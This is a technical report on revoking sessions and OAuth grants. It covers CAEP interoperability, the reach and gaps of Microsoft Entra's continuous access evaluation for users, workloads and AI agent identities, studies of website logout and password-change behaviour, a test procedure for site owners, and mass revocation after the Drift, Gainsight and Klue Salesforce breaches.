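The final standards leave enough choices open that two conforming products may not work together. The CAEP Interoperability Profile is meant to fix this by setting minimum requirements. SGNL (2023) published an early draft that required receivers to support both push and poll delivery and to assume that a stream covers every subject. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), the July draft, also covers using OAuth to authorise access to the stream interface. *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (OpenID Foundation, 2026), the February draft, describes uses of session-revoked and credential-change but doesn't require a product to support all of them. A buyer should still ask whether a product that claims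 compliance acts on session-revoked.

The profile isn't final. OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) opened a 60-day review on 27 July, with a vote to follow from 26 September. On 12 September the working group's chairs confirmed that the text needed changes, and on 15 September the group agreed to make them and restart the review process. The new schedule consists of a 15-day working group review, another 60-day public review and a 14-day member vote. Even if the changes had been made immediately, the vote couldn't have ended before mid-December 2026.

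Microsoft Entra has its own form of continuous access evaluation. It is harder to tell who uses the standards outside Microsoft's services. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced that Apple, IBM and Okta had "already adopted these protocols", but didn't name the products or say whether they send events, receive them or both.

Documentation from the operators themselves is more specific:

| Operator | Role | What the documentation shows |
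|---|---|---|
| Google | Transmitter | An existing RISC service that predates the final format |
| SailPoint | Transmitter | Session revocation events when an employee's status changes |
| Login.gov | Receiver | Some RISC events, sent by partner organisations |

The entry for Google is an exception because it comes from the RISC standard rather than from Google. Scurtescu and colleagues warn that Google's transmitter labels the subject identifier's type "subject_type", where the standard requires "format". A receiver written only from the standard might therefore fail to identify whom Google's events are about. They advise developers to add a workaround that will keep working if Google changes the field.

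SailPoint sells software that manages employees' accounts. Its *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* documentation describes a service that watches for changes to those accounts and sends session revocation events to outside receivers. Ana's employer would need this kind of transmitter when she leaves. The documentation shows that customers can set up a stream of these events, but not how many have done so or what their receivers do with the events.

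Login.gov is the US government's shared login service. Its developer page, *Security Events*, invites partners to report security changes, such as when a user should reset their password. Partners' applications send these reports to the login service, but Ana's employer needs events to go the other way. To stop her assistant, the employer needs the chat service to be a receiver that cancels grants as well as browser sessions when a session-revoked event arrives.

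## Microsoft Entra: continuous access evaluation in large-scale use

Microsoft Entra ID sends revocation events mainly to services that Microsoft also runs, such as its email service Exchange Online. Those services can then refuse an access token within minutes, even if it has a day left before it expires. Microsoft calls this continuous access evaluation (CAE) and bases it on CAEP, the standard for session events. Graslie's *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* explains that CAE has been generally available since January 2022 and is on by default for every customer. CAE works well against a stolen Outlook token, but most of Microsoft's other services don't support it, and what it does for AI agents is only partly documented.

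### Revoking a session while Outlook holds a valid token

Suppose Ana's employer uses Microsoft 365, and Outlook on her laptop gets her mail from Exchange. An administrator suspects that someone has copied her tokens and revokes her sessions at 9:10. The steps follow Microsoft's description of the process, and the request details come from *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, an analysis by the German security company ERNW.

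1. At 9:00 Outlook sends Entra a refresh token and asks for an access token for Exchange. It adds a parameter to show that it can handle a refusal before the token expires:

```
claims={"access_token":{"xms_cc":{"values":["cp1"]}}}
```

2. Exchange also supports CAE, so Entra returns an access token that contains the claim "xms_cc" with the value "cp1". The token may last up to 28 hours, until 13:00 the next day.
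3. At 9:10 the administrator revokes all of Ana's refresh tokens. Entra sends a revocation event to Exchange.
4. Outlook sends its access token with the next request. Exchange validates the token and checks whether it has received a revocation event for Ana.
5. Exchange finds the event and refuses the request. Its response might look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer claims="(encoded challenge)"
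```

6. Outlook ignores the access token in its cache and sends its refresh token to Entra, together with the challenge.
7. Entra re-evaluates Ana's access, refuses to renew it and asks her to log in again.

The encoded text in step 5 is a claims challenge, which tells the client that it needs a new token even though the old one hasn't expired. Before CAE, a client reused its cached token until it expired, so Outlook had to change as well as Exchange.

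Revoking sessions cuts off a thief who has Ana's tokens but can't log in as her. Ana can still get back in by entering her password at step 7, so if she has left the company, the administrator has to disable her account.

### Checking the network location at Exchange

Exchange can also refuse a token without receiving an event. If Ana's employer allows access to mail only from the office network, Entra copies that rule to Exchange in advance. When a thief uses Ana's token from another network, Exchange compares the request's IP address with the rule and returns a 401 with a claims challenge. A client that understands the challenge goes back to Entra, which also checks the address and denies access. Exchange's check is immediate because it already has the rule and the address.

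The two servers may receive the same person's traffic from different IP addresses. For example, a company might send login traffic through its office network but let mail traffic go straight to the internet. Exchange then receives requests from a forbidden address, while Entra receives them from an allowed one. By default, Entra then issues a one-hour token that suspends the address check at Exchange, so the employee can keep working. Someone who copied that token could use it from another network for the rest of the hour. Microsoft offers a strict mode without this exception and describes it as a preview feature for companies with stable networks.

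The rule also has to list IP addresses. CAE can't enforce rules based on a country, and it stops checking locations in real time if a customer's policies contain more than 5,000 address ranges. In either case, Entra issues a one-hour token.

### Which events count, and how quickly

Microsoft lists these critical events:

- an administrator deletes or disables the user's account
- someone changes or resets the user's password
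- an administrator enables multifactor authentication for the user
- an administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens
- Entra ID Protection, Microsoft's detection service, rates the user as high-risk

Exchange, SharePoint and Teams subscribe to critical events, but SharePoint doesn't support the event for high-risk users, which also requires a more expensive licence (Entra ID P2). ERNW found that the multifactor authentication event occurs only when an administrator uses an older setting for individual users. Most organisations now require multifactor authentication through a general access policy, which doesn't trigger the event.

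Microsoft aims for near real time, with a delay of up to 15 minutes while an event spreads. Weinert (2020) gave the same limit in *Moving towards real time policy and security enforcement*, when Microsoft announced CAE. ERNW measured the delay at four services by triggering each event and sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused the token.

| Change | Microsoft's published delay | ERNW's measurements |
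|---|---|---|
| Most critical events | Up to 15 minutes | SharePoint and Teams: mostly 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange: often up to 5 minutes. Microsoft Graph: a few seconds to several minutes |
| High user risk | Up to 15 minutes | Often 2 to 5 minutes, even at the faster services |
| User moves to a forbidden IP address | None | 0 seconds in every test |
| Administrator changes an access policy or a group's members | Up to a day, or 2 hours in some cases | Not reported |

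ERNW ran each test only three times, so the results don't rule out a 15-minute delay.

The last row of the table matters most in an emergency. If an administrator responds to a theft by adding a policy that blocks Ana, Exchange may keep applying the old policy until the next day. Microsoft advises revoking the user's sessions if the change has to take effect immediately.

Restoring access to an account disabled by mistake can take longer than cutting it off. After an administrator re-enables the account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

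### Support in Microsoft's own applications

The same user may have CAE in one application and not in another. The table summarises the combinations Microsoft lists for enforcing access policies inside a service.

| Client | With Exchange | With SharePoint |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook, in a browser or installed | Supported | Supported |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint, installed | Supported | Supported |
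| Word, Excel and PowerPoint, in a browser | Not supported | Not supported |
| OneDrive in a browser, on iOS or on Android | Not listed | Supported |
| OneDrive on Windows or Mac | Not listed | Not supported |
| Teams | Partly supported | Partly supported |

Teams consists of several services, and its chat and call services don't follow rules based on IP addresses.

Some access can also continue inside a supported application. When several people are editing a document together, a policy change that revokes one person's access may not take effect until that person closes the document or application. If the employer has an IP address rule, access ends after an hour at the latest, and an administrator can shorten that to 15 minutes. Outlook's push notifications can show a message preview on a phone outside the allowed network, because Exchange sends them without checking the location.

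### The argument over 28-hour tokens

Microsoft lengthened token lifetimes from 60–90 minutes to as much as 28 hours for clients and services that use CAE, although most advice on token security favours shorter lifetimes. It had first tried shortening them, but Weinert reported that this could make applications less reliable without eliminating the risk. The first CAE tokens, in 2020, lasted 24 hours.

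Microsoft argues that access no longer has to end through token expiry, because critical events and policy checks now determine when it ends. Longer-lived tokens make the service more stable. For a million clients that renew only at expiry, moving from one-hour to 28-hour tokens reduces the load from 278 refreshes a second to about 10. A ten-minute Entra outage then cuts off about one client in 170 instead of one in six.

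Graslie agrees with Microsoft when both the client and the service support CAE. The service can then refuse a 28-hour token as soon as it receives an event, whereas an ordinary one-hour token normally works until it expires. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* calls Microsoft's position reasonable if all applications and clients use CAE, but objects that not all of them do.

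This objection is somewhat too broad. Clients that can't handle a claims challenge don't get the long tokens, so a service without CAE doesn't create a 28-hour exposure by itself. The danger is that a service that supports CAE will keep accepting a long token after something happens that doesn't produce an event or that the service doesn't act on. For instance, if Entra ID Protection rates Ana as high-risk and nobody revokes her sessions, SharePoint may keep accepting her token.

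A rough calculation shows how reliable the events have to be. When an administrator blocks renewal, a one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average and a 28-hour token has 840. If services enforce a share *p* of revocations after five minutes and miss the rest, the average delay with the long token is

5*p* + 840(1 − *p*) minutes

This is less than 30 minutes only if *p* is above 97%. If enforcement takes 15 minutes, *p* has to be above 98%. Nobody has published that share for Microsoft's services.

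The calculation also leaves out thefts that nobody notices. A thief who has copied only an access token can use it for up to 28 hours instead of 90 minutes if nothing triggers an event. ERNW raises the same objection, but found that only 7 of the 33 CAE-capable services in its sample issued tokens with the longer lifetime.

An administrator can avoid the long tokens by adding a sign-in frequency rule to an access policy. ERNW found that setting the rule to any value returns the token lifetime to 60 to 90 minutes, while CAE events still apply. This seems sensible for sensitive accounts, but it loses the protection against outages.

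### Services and clients outside CAE

ERNW tested how widely Microsoft has adopted CAE by requesting tokens for a long list of Microsoft services. Each request included the parameter from step 1, so the token for any service that supported CAE would contain the matching claim. ERNW received tokens for 780 services and could read 740 of them. Only 33 of those 740 (4.5%) had the claim.

Supported services included Azure DevOps, Power BI and the business database Dataverse. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, which controls a customer's cloud servers, or in Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys. An agent with access to Key Vault could do a lot of damage in an hour. The 4.5% figure gives equal weight to an obscure internal service and Exchange, so it doesn't measure the share of everyday activity that CAE protects.

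Microsoft is still adding CAE to more services. According to Microsoft, Azure DevOps could take up to an hour to react when an administrator deleted a user before it adopted CAE. In January 2026, Microsoft began rolling out CAE to Power Platform, its tools for building business applications.

A client chooses whether to request a CAE token, and the service can't require one. ERNW saw Microsoft's own applications regularly request ordinary tokens from services that support CAE. A thief with a copied refresh token can also request an ordinary token, unless Entra has tied the refresh token to a device. The resulting access token lasts only 60 to 90 minutes, but according to ERNW, CAE events don't revoke it.

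There may be exceptions. Fabian Bader, a security researcher whose earlier tests ERNW describes, found that Microsoft Graph also refused some ordinary tokens after an administrator disabled or deleted the account. Bader ran each test once, so relying on this behaviour would be unwise.

Entra's sign-in logs show whether each sign-in used a CAE token. Office 365 for IT Pros searched 30 days of its own small organisation's logs and found 38 sign-ins that did, including 24 for SharePoint and 13 for the Microsoft 365 administration site. An administrator can run the same search to find applications that use ordinary tokens.

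CAE doesn't support guest accounts, which companies create for outsiders. If Ana is a contractor with a guest account, her access may continue after an administrator disables the account. Graslie warns that most organisations have more guests than they realise and watch them less closely.

**Other companies' APIs.** Suppose Ana's employer builds a payroll API that accepts Entra tokens. The API can't subscribe to CAE events, because Microsoft offers no public interface for this. It also can't check each token with Entra. ERNW notes that Entra supports neither the standard introspection endpoint nor the standard revocation endpoint, and that Microsoft considers a request to the issuer on every call too resource-intensive.

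Microsoft's partial solution is to put such an API behind Global Secure Access, its network gateway service, so that CAE covers the token that lets a user reach the gateway. Otherwise, the employer has to build its own denylist or accept a delay of up to 90 minutes.

### Workload identities

An application that works without a user has its own identity in Entra, called a service principal. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes much narrower coverage for these than for people:

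| Question | What Microsoft supports |
|---|---|
| Which service enforces CAE? | Microsoft Graph only, the shared interface to mail, calendars, files and user accounts |
| Which applications can use it? | Those an organisation has registered for its own business |
| What ends access early? | An administrator disables or deletes the service principal, or Entra ID Protection rates it high-risk |
| What else does Graph check? | Policies on location and risk |
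| What is left out? | Managed identities, which Azure creates for software running on its servers |

The developer has to opt in by requesting the same "xms_cc" claim. According to Microsoft, an application that does so receives tokens that last 24 hours.

Suppose Ana's assistant runs as such an application and reads calendars through Graph. If an administrator disables its service principal, Graph should start refusing its token. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* describes how, with CAE on, a long import of account data from Entra fails partway if somebody disables or deletes the importing software's service principal. An administrator would want the same to happen to an agent in the middle of a task.

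Disabling the service principal is safer than other ways of cutting off the assistant, which may not work as quickly. Deleting the client secret that the assistant uses to prove its identity to Entra isn't one of the three events, and neither is removing one of its permissions. With a 24-hour token, the assistant might therefore keep a removed permission until the next day.

An administrator can also mark a service principal as compromised, which raises its risk level. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that Entra revokes the principal's access through CAE in response, and recommends a policy that blocks risky service principals from getting new tokens.

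The kind of application matters, as an older test shows. In *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, Michev describes deleting the service principal of Graph Explorer, Microsoft's tool for trying out Graph requests, and still being able to use its token. Graph Explorer acts for a logged-in user and belongs to Microsoft, so it probably falls outside the coverage for an organisation's own applications.

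### Entra's agent identities

Entra also has identities specifically for AI agents. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) confirms that these identities use the existing system of service principals. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) explains that each agent comes from a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent created from it.

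Microsoft describes three ways for an agent to get access. Its documentation for agents says "some resources" support CAE for "specific events", but not which resources or which events. The right-hand column below therefore combines that documentation with the rules for users and service principals.

| How the agent works | Who the token represents | What should end access early |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a user | The user | Critical events about that user, if the service supports CAE and the token has the CAE claim |
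| With its own identity | The agent | Possibly disabling or deleting the agent, at Microsoft Graph; not confirmed for agents |
| With its own user account, including a mailbox | That account | Possibly disabling the account or revoking its refresh tokens; not confirmed for agents |

If the assistant works on Ana's behalf, revoking her sessions could stop it at Exchange. If it has its own identity, events about Ana don't affect it, and the administrator has to act on the agent itself. An agent's user account has no password or multifactor authentication of its own, so password and multifactor authentication events can never stop it.

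The obvious way to cut off an agent in an emergency is the "Disable" button. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* says that a disabled agent can't receive tokens or authenticate. A September update to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) likewise says that disabling an agent blocks users from it and stops Entra from issuing it tokens. Neither document says that services will refuse tokens the agent already has.

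Many services probably won't reject a disabled agent's token before it expires. Microsoft tells API developers to validate an agent's token by checking its issuer, audience, expiry time, permissions, tenant and the claims that identify the agent. The list doesn't include a revocation check. An API that makes only these checks would accept a disabled agent's token for up to 90 minutes, and an agent making two calls a second could make 10,800 calls in that time.

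Entra ID Protection can flag an agent for a sudden rise in logins or attempts to reach unfamiliar services. But all its agent detections ran offline in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* (2026), notes for a research prototype, so they don't block a suspicious request as it happens. Entra applies the resulting risk level when the agent next asks for a token, and only if the organisation has a policy that blocks risky agents. Microsoft warns that without such a policy, a compromised agent can keep its access indefinitely.

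Microsoft notes that the sign-in frequency rule that shortens users' tokens isn't available for agent identities. An agent that uses an API key instead of an Entra token bypasses all of these controls.

Until Microsoft documents agent coverage more precisely, an administrator should assume that a disabled agent can keep working until its last access token expires. Blocking renewal is still worthwhile, but an agent that could do serious harm in an hour needs another control, such as a gateway that can reject its calls.

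### Why this is easier inside one company

Microsoft controls the issuer, the API and the client involved when Ana's administrator revokes her sessions. It can require Exchange to refuse her token when the revocation event arrives, whereas a receiver under the Shared Signals Framework may ignore the event. Exchange and Entra also use the same directory, so they don't have to match her email address with another company's user ID. And Microsoft could update Outlook to handle claims challenges before Exchange began sending them.

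Microsoft could also start before other companies agreed on a standard. Weinert announced a "Microsoft-specific initial implementation" in April 2020, more than five years before the OpenID Foundation approved the final version of CAEP. He said Microsoft would adopt the standard once it was ratified, so that other services could take part. In September 2026, ERNW still found no public way for another company's API to join.

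By contrast, three separate companies run the identity provider, the chat service and Ana's assistant. Each pays for its own changes, and none can make the others change first. Microsoft controlled all three parts and still had applications requesting ordinary tokens more than four years after CAE became generally available.

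## Testing whether logout and password changes end sessions

Revocation should be easier for a website that runs its own logins than for Microsoft, because the site creates and checks its own sessions and doesn't have to notify another company. Even so, researchers have found sites where a session still works ten days after the user logged out. During that time, anyone with a copy of the session cookie keeps the user's access, whether it's a thief or a program acting on the user's behalf.

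### After a password change

In *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*, Krause, Suray and colleagues (2026) studied what popular websites do when someone sets a new password. They started with the top 402 sites on Tranco, a popularity ranking, and excluded 291, for instance because a site required a subscription, asked for a passport or banned the test account. They created accounts on the other 111 between September 2024 and February 2025.

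Two researchers separately went through each site's password change, for people who know their current password, and its password reset, for people who have forgotten it. They used new browser profiles and recorded their screens so they could settle disagreements by watching the recordings. Not every site had both processes.

| What the researchers recorded | Password change (96 sites) | Password reset (109 sites) |
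|---|---|---|
| The site said that all sessions would end | 8 (8%) | 7 (6%) |
| The site said that some sessions would end, but not the current one | 12 (13%) | 4 (4%) |
| The site ended the current session without warning | 21 (22%) | Not applicable |

Krause and colleagues conclude that sessions on other devices usually survive a new password. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because their protocol records what each site told the user but doesn't check a second device. It would count a site that silently ends every session as a failure, and a site that promises to end them but doesn't as a success. Some of the 21 sites in the last row may well have ended all the user's sessions. But even if all 21 did, at least 55 of the 96 sites gave no sign that a password change had ended any session.

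Some sites only offered to end the other sessions, which helps only the users who accept. Krause and colleagues don't count these sites separately.

### After a logout

*Measuring Web Session Security at Scale*, a larger study by Calzavara, Jonker and colleagues, tested sessions directly. It used passwords shared on BugMeNot, a public database of logins, and a list of sites from spring 2020. The researchers' software logged in to each site, saved the cookies, logged out and then tried the saved cookies again. It successfully logged out of 3,302 sites.

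| When the site stopped accepting the saved cookies | Sites |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 2,601 (79%) |
| Within five minutes | 97 (3%) |
| Between five minutes and ten days | 135 (4%) |
| Still accepted after ten days | 469 (14%) |

(The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 8%, because it divides by all 6,124 sites in the security analysis, including those where the software couldn't log out.)

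Popular sites did no better. Among the 169 tested sites in the top 10,000, 32 (19%) still accepted the cookies after ten days. One of the 32 was Flattr, which handled small donations. BugMeNot excludes sites with paid content and has few accounts that people value, so the results provide little evidence about banks. They are also about six years old, and some of these sites have probably improved since.

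On 1,398 of the 6,124 sites (23%), someone who could intercept and alter the user's network traffic could also steal the login cookies. Logging out should at least make a stolen cookie useless.

### After removing access at Facebook

Ending access is harder when people log in to a site with a Facebook or Google account, because the site keeps its own session.

In *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?* (2018), Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues tested 29 websites and 66 iPhone apps that accepted Facebook logins. They used a stolen Facebook session to enter a test user's account at each service, then tried to lock the intruder out. They separately tested logging out of Facebook and the service, changing both passwords, removing the service in Facebook's settings and ending the service's active sessions, where it offered these options.

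Only 10 of the 95 services let users manage their sessions. At 71 services (75%), the user had no way to lock the intruder out. At the travel site Kayak, the intruder could still read part of the account after the user had taken every available action. At the book review site Goodreads, removing access and ending all sessions stopped the intruder on the website but not in the app.

Ending sessions also doesn't keep out an intruder who can log in again. Fifteen of the 29 websites let someone with an open session change the account's email address without entering a password. The intruder could then set a new password, in some cases through a reset link sent to the new address.

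*Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws in Single Sign-On* (Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis, 2022) describes software that automates part of this work. The software logged in to sites through Facebook, saved the sites' cookies and removed the sites' access in Facebook's settings. It could reliably tell whether it was logged in on 470 sites. Of these, 68 logged the user out after the removal, but 60 of the 68 also did so in a comparison group where nobody had removed access, because their cookies had expired. That left 8 sites (1.7%) that responded to the removal, while 318 (67%) still accepted the cookies ten days later.

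The sites outside the 1.7% may still have had working logout buttons. Someone who removes a site at Facebook may only want to stop sharing data with it, and the site may treat its own session as separate. But a user who removes the site because of a break-in will probably expect the intruder to lose access. The researchers manually repeated the test with Google and Apple logins on samples of 50 sites each, and the sites behaved the same way.

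### Why sessions survive

The simplest cause is a logout that affects only the browser. The site might respond to a click on "Log out" with an instruction like this:

```
Set-Cookie: session=; Max-Age=0
```

When a user logs out, the browser deletes its cookie and shows the login page. If the site doesn't also delete the session record on its server, a copy of the cookie still works, but the user sees the same page either way. A site that stores a JWT in the cookie may have no session record to delete and would need something like a denylist to reject the token before it expires.

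A password change can fail to end existing sessions because the site usually checks the password only at login. The site might keep passwords in one table and sessions in another, with a random identifier, a user and an expiry date for each session. Changing the password updates the first table, but the sessions in the second stay valid unless the developer also deletes them or rejects sessions issued before a cutoff time.

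Sessions that began with a Facebook login last because the site sets its own cookie after Facebook confirms who the user is, and doesn't need to contact Facebook again until that cookie stops working. In the 2022 audit, Ghasemisharif and colleagues found that 48% of the sites they could measure still accepted cookies 40 days after login. Facebook offered developers software that could check whether a user's permission was still valid, but using it made no apparent difference to whether a site logged people out.

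The identity provider may not know which sites to notify. *Logout in Single Sign-on Systems* describes a setup where the provider confirms the user's identity to each site but keeps no record of the sites. Even if the provider has a list, it may have to send the logout through the user's browser. REFEDS, a group for research and education login services, says providers probably do this mostly with hidden frames, which are small invisible pages that contact each site. Many sites need their own cookie from the browser to find the session. A thief who logged in separately has a different cookie in a different browser, so logging out in Ana's browser may not end the thief's session.

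In the 2018 study, Ghasemisharif and colleagues proposed a remedy called single sign-off. The identity provider would keep a list of every site the user had entered and send each one a signed message directly. The site would then end all of the user's sessions and cancel their tokens. The researchers had designed this but not built it. It closely resembles Global Token Revocation and has the same weakness, which is that every site has to support it.

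### Should other devices stay logged in?

Most reasons for changing a password don't involve an intruder. Someone who resets a forgotten password may not want to log in again on a phone, a tablet and a television. Krause and colleagues note that someone making a routine change may want something different from someone who wants to stop sharing a password. They recommend that sites list the other sessions and offer to end them.

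Logging out every device can also help an intruder. In the study, 16 of the 96 password-change forms didn't ask for the current password. Unless the site checks the user's identity another way, a thief with a copied session could set a new password and lock the owner out of every device. The owner might not find out why, since 34 of the 96 sites sent no notice of the change.

However, asking a user who suspects a break-in to pick out the suspicious device is risky, because they may not know which session belongs to the intruder. *Account Security Interfaces*, by Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues, tested the device lists and activity logs of four major services in 2023 and found that an attacker could hide a login or falsify its details at all four. *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, by Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, later surveyed security notifications and logs at 100 popular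 services. Krause and colleagues cite that survey as evidence that even experts find these notifications and logs hard to use.

In 2018, Facebook's default after a password change left an intruder logged in unless the user chose to end other sessions. Ghasemisharif and colleagues argued that users should not be given this choice after a break-in, because they might choose wrongly.

It seems best to end all other sessions by default and let users keep them only after a routine password change. After a reset, the site usually can't tell whether the user forgot the password or is recovering a stolen account, so it should end every session. *Lost and Found* (Black Hat, 2025), a conference talk on account recovery, also describes ending existing sessions as part of the process. The drawback is a few extra logins, provided the site asks for the current password before a change and notifies the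 user afterwards.

### A test for site owners

A site owner can check what happens to old sessions by using a test account, two browsers (A and B) and a saved copy of A's cookies. The copy represents what a thief would have after stealing the session but not the password.

1. Log in to the account in both browsers.
2. Copy A's cookies into a clean browser profile and open a page that only this user can see, such as the account settings. If the copy doesn't work at this point, the site may tie sessions to a particular browser, and a later refusal won't prove that it ended the session.
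3. Carry out the first action in the table below and write down the time.
4. Request the page every ten seconds from A, from B and with the saved cookies. Record when each one first fails. If any still works after five minutes, try again the next day and after ten days.
5. Log in again, save new cookies and repeat the test for the next action. Leave account disablement until last.

| Action | Browser A | Saved copy of A's session | Browser B |
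|---|---|---|---|
| Log out in A | Should stop | Should stop | Normally continues |
| Change the password in A | May continue | Should stop | Should stop, unless the user chose to keep it |
| Disable the account as an administrator | Should stop | Should stop | Should stop |

The saved copy can reveal a fault that a test with only two browsers would miss. Suppose a site ends every session except the current one after a password change. Browser B is logged out, so the site appears to pass. But if browser A keeps its old session identifier, a thief who copied A's cookie also stays logged in. The site has to give A a new identifier and cancel the old one.

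Reloading the page from the server is important because a browser may show a stored copy of a private page after logout. Trying a harmless change, such as editing the display name, also helps, because the site may check changes more strictly than reading.

A session can also time out during the test. Y-Security's *Testing for Logout Functionality* (2026) suggests an inactivity limit of no more than 15 minutes for banking, but accepts an hour or more for a forum. A tester can check for this by leaving a second test account logged in and requesting the same page on the same schedule, without revoking anything. If both accounts lose access at the same time, the cause was probably a timeout.

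If the site accepts logins from an identity provider, it is worth repeating the test with one of those logins and also disabling the account at the provider. After an ordinary logout, the provider may let the user straight back in without a password. The site has then created a new session, which can look like a failed logout. Resending the saved cookies will show whether the old session ended.

Password resets and mobile apps need their own tests. A reset may run different code from a password change, and the app may keep working after the website has logged the intruder out, as happened at Goodreads. A session test also doesn't cover access granted to other applications, which can survive a password change.

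## Revoking every customer's grants after an integration is breached

A vendor whose software works inside its customers' accounts on other services holds tokens for all of those accounts, so one break-in can expose every customer. The remedy is mass revocation, which means cancelling all the grants customers have given that vendor. In three recent cases, the stolen tokens kept working for between one day and four weeks after their first known misuse. Some customers heard about the theft only after the tokens had stopped working.

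### The steps, and who can take them

Suppose 300 companies, including Ana's employer, have connected the scheduling assistant to their calendars, and a thief copies the database where the assistant's vendor keeps its tokens. Google is the platform that issued the tokens, and the 300 companies are the vendor's customers.

1. Find out which tokens the vendor held. The vendor can search its database, and the platform can look up every grant to the vendor's application. A customer can see only its own grants. Nothing breaks yet.
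2. Revoke the refresh tokens and grants. The platform can cancel all of them, the vendor can send its tokens to the revocation endpoint, and each customer can remove the vendor's access to its own account. Synchronisation and scheduled jobs fail at the next renewal.
3. Disable the application. Only the platform can do this for everyone. Customers can no longer approve the assistant again, even if the thief never touched their data.
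4. Replace the client secret, which the vendor's software uses to identify itself to the platform. If the platform requires the secret at each renewal, a thief who has only the refresh tokens and the old secret can't renew. The vendor usually does this, and any of its servers that still use the old secret stop working.
5. Search the stolen data for other credentials, such as a password that someone typed into a calendar entry. This falls mainly to the customer, who knows what its credentials open. Revoking each one breaks whatever depends on it.
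6. Reauthorise. An administrator or user at each customer logs in and approves the assistant again.

The first step has to include saving the list of users who granted the integration access. After a breach involving Gainsight, which sells customer-management software, Salesforce deleted the tokens it had issued to Gainsight. A commentator quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, objected that this also removed the records customers needed to identify those users.

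The platform's records are a safer source for that list than the vendor's own database, which may be incomplete. In *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, Gainsight's chief technology officer reports that of the 285 stolen tokens in a file, only about 23% were still in Gainsight's systems. Customers had replaced the rest over the years. If a vendor overwrites a token without revoking the old one at the platform, the vendor no longer has a copy of the old token, but the stolen copy may still work.

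Revoking the grants may also leave sessions open. Huntress (2026), a security company that lost data in another of these breaches, warns that revoking integrations may not be enough and suggests ending all active sessions at the affected services. FINRA oversees US brokerage firms, and its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) tells them to revoke the vendor's tokens and end its sessions.

### Three breaches through Salesforce

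Salesforce stores companies' records about their customers, and many vendors' products connect to it, including Drift, a chatbot owned by Salesloft. Material Security, which sells software for controlling such connections, wrote in The Hacker News that the thief reached more than 700 organisations through Drift in August 2025. The Gainsight breach followed in November, and Klue, a market-intelligence company, was breached in June 2026.

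The dates for Drift come from Salesloft's *Important Update Regarding Drift Security* (2025), Cloudflare (an internet company and one of the victims, 2025), and *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025). The dates for Klue come mainly from Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) and Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026).

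| | Drift | Gainsight | Klue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief obtains the tokens | By early August 2025 | Around August 2023 | 11 June 2026 |
| First known use | 8 August | 22 October 2025 to test them, 16 November to call Salesforce's APIs | 11 June |
| Someone notices | By 20 August | 19 November (Salesforce) | 12 June (Salesforce) |
| Salesforce tokens stop working | 20 August | 19 November | 12 or 13 June |
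| Salesforce restricts the application | Out of its app store on 20 August, connection disabled by 27 August | Out of its app store on 19 November | Connection disabled by 17 June |
| Customers hear | 20 August on Salesloft's website, 23 August directly at Cloudflare | While Salesforce was still investigating | 13 June in a general alert, 16 June directly at some companies |

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift on 20 August. According to Cloudflare's logs, the thief had already copied the text of its support cases on 17 August, in an export that took 3 minutes and 22 seconds.

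Customers could still reconnect after the revocation. Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign* reports that Salesloft told administrators to disconnect and reconnect the Salesforce integration. This was risky because nobody yet knew how the thief had got the tokens. The thief had taken them from Drift's own cloud servers, so a new token would have gone into a system the thief had already breached. Salesforce prevented reconnection a week later by disabling the Drift connection. On 28 August Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

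Salesforce also disabled every other Salesloft integration that same day as a precaution, according to its *Security Advisories*. Investigators later found only limited reconnaissance in the main Salesloft application, but its customers lost their connection to Salesforce for ten days. Salesloft and Salesforce kept running separately in the meantime, so Salesloft's staff had to help customers reconcile the two sets of data before switching synchronisation back on. Drift was still offline on 13 September.

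Cloudflare went further than its vendors had. It disabled the Drift user account in its own Salesforce system, revoked Drift's client ID and secrets, and disconnected all its other Salesforce integrations. It then reconnected those one at a time with new secrets. It also searched the stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted in while asking for help. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and found no suspicious use of them. Revoking Drift's access could not have cancelled these tokens, because Cloudflare had issued them.

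**Klue.** Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026), dated 17 June, announces that the Klue connection has been disabled but doesn't give the day it happened. Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data* (2026) dates the disabling to 17 June, five days after Klue learned of the theft on 12 June, but Salesforce may have acted sooner.

The stolen tokens had probably stopped working by then. Klue says Salesforce alerted it on 12 June and that it replaced its OAuth credentials the same morning. Datadog Security Labs agrees that Klue cut off access to Salesforce that day, but dates the revocation for all customers to 13 June. Both accounts could be right, because Klue had integrations with nine services and may have started with Salesforce. Tines (2026), one of the affected customers, found no unauthorised access after 12 June.

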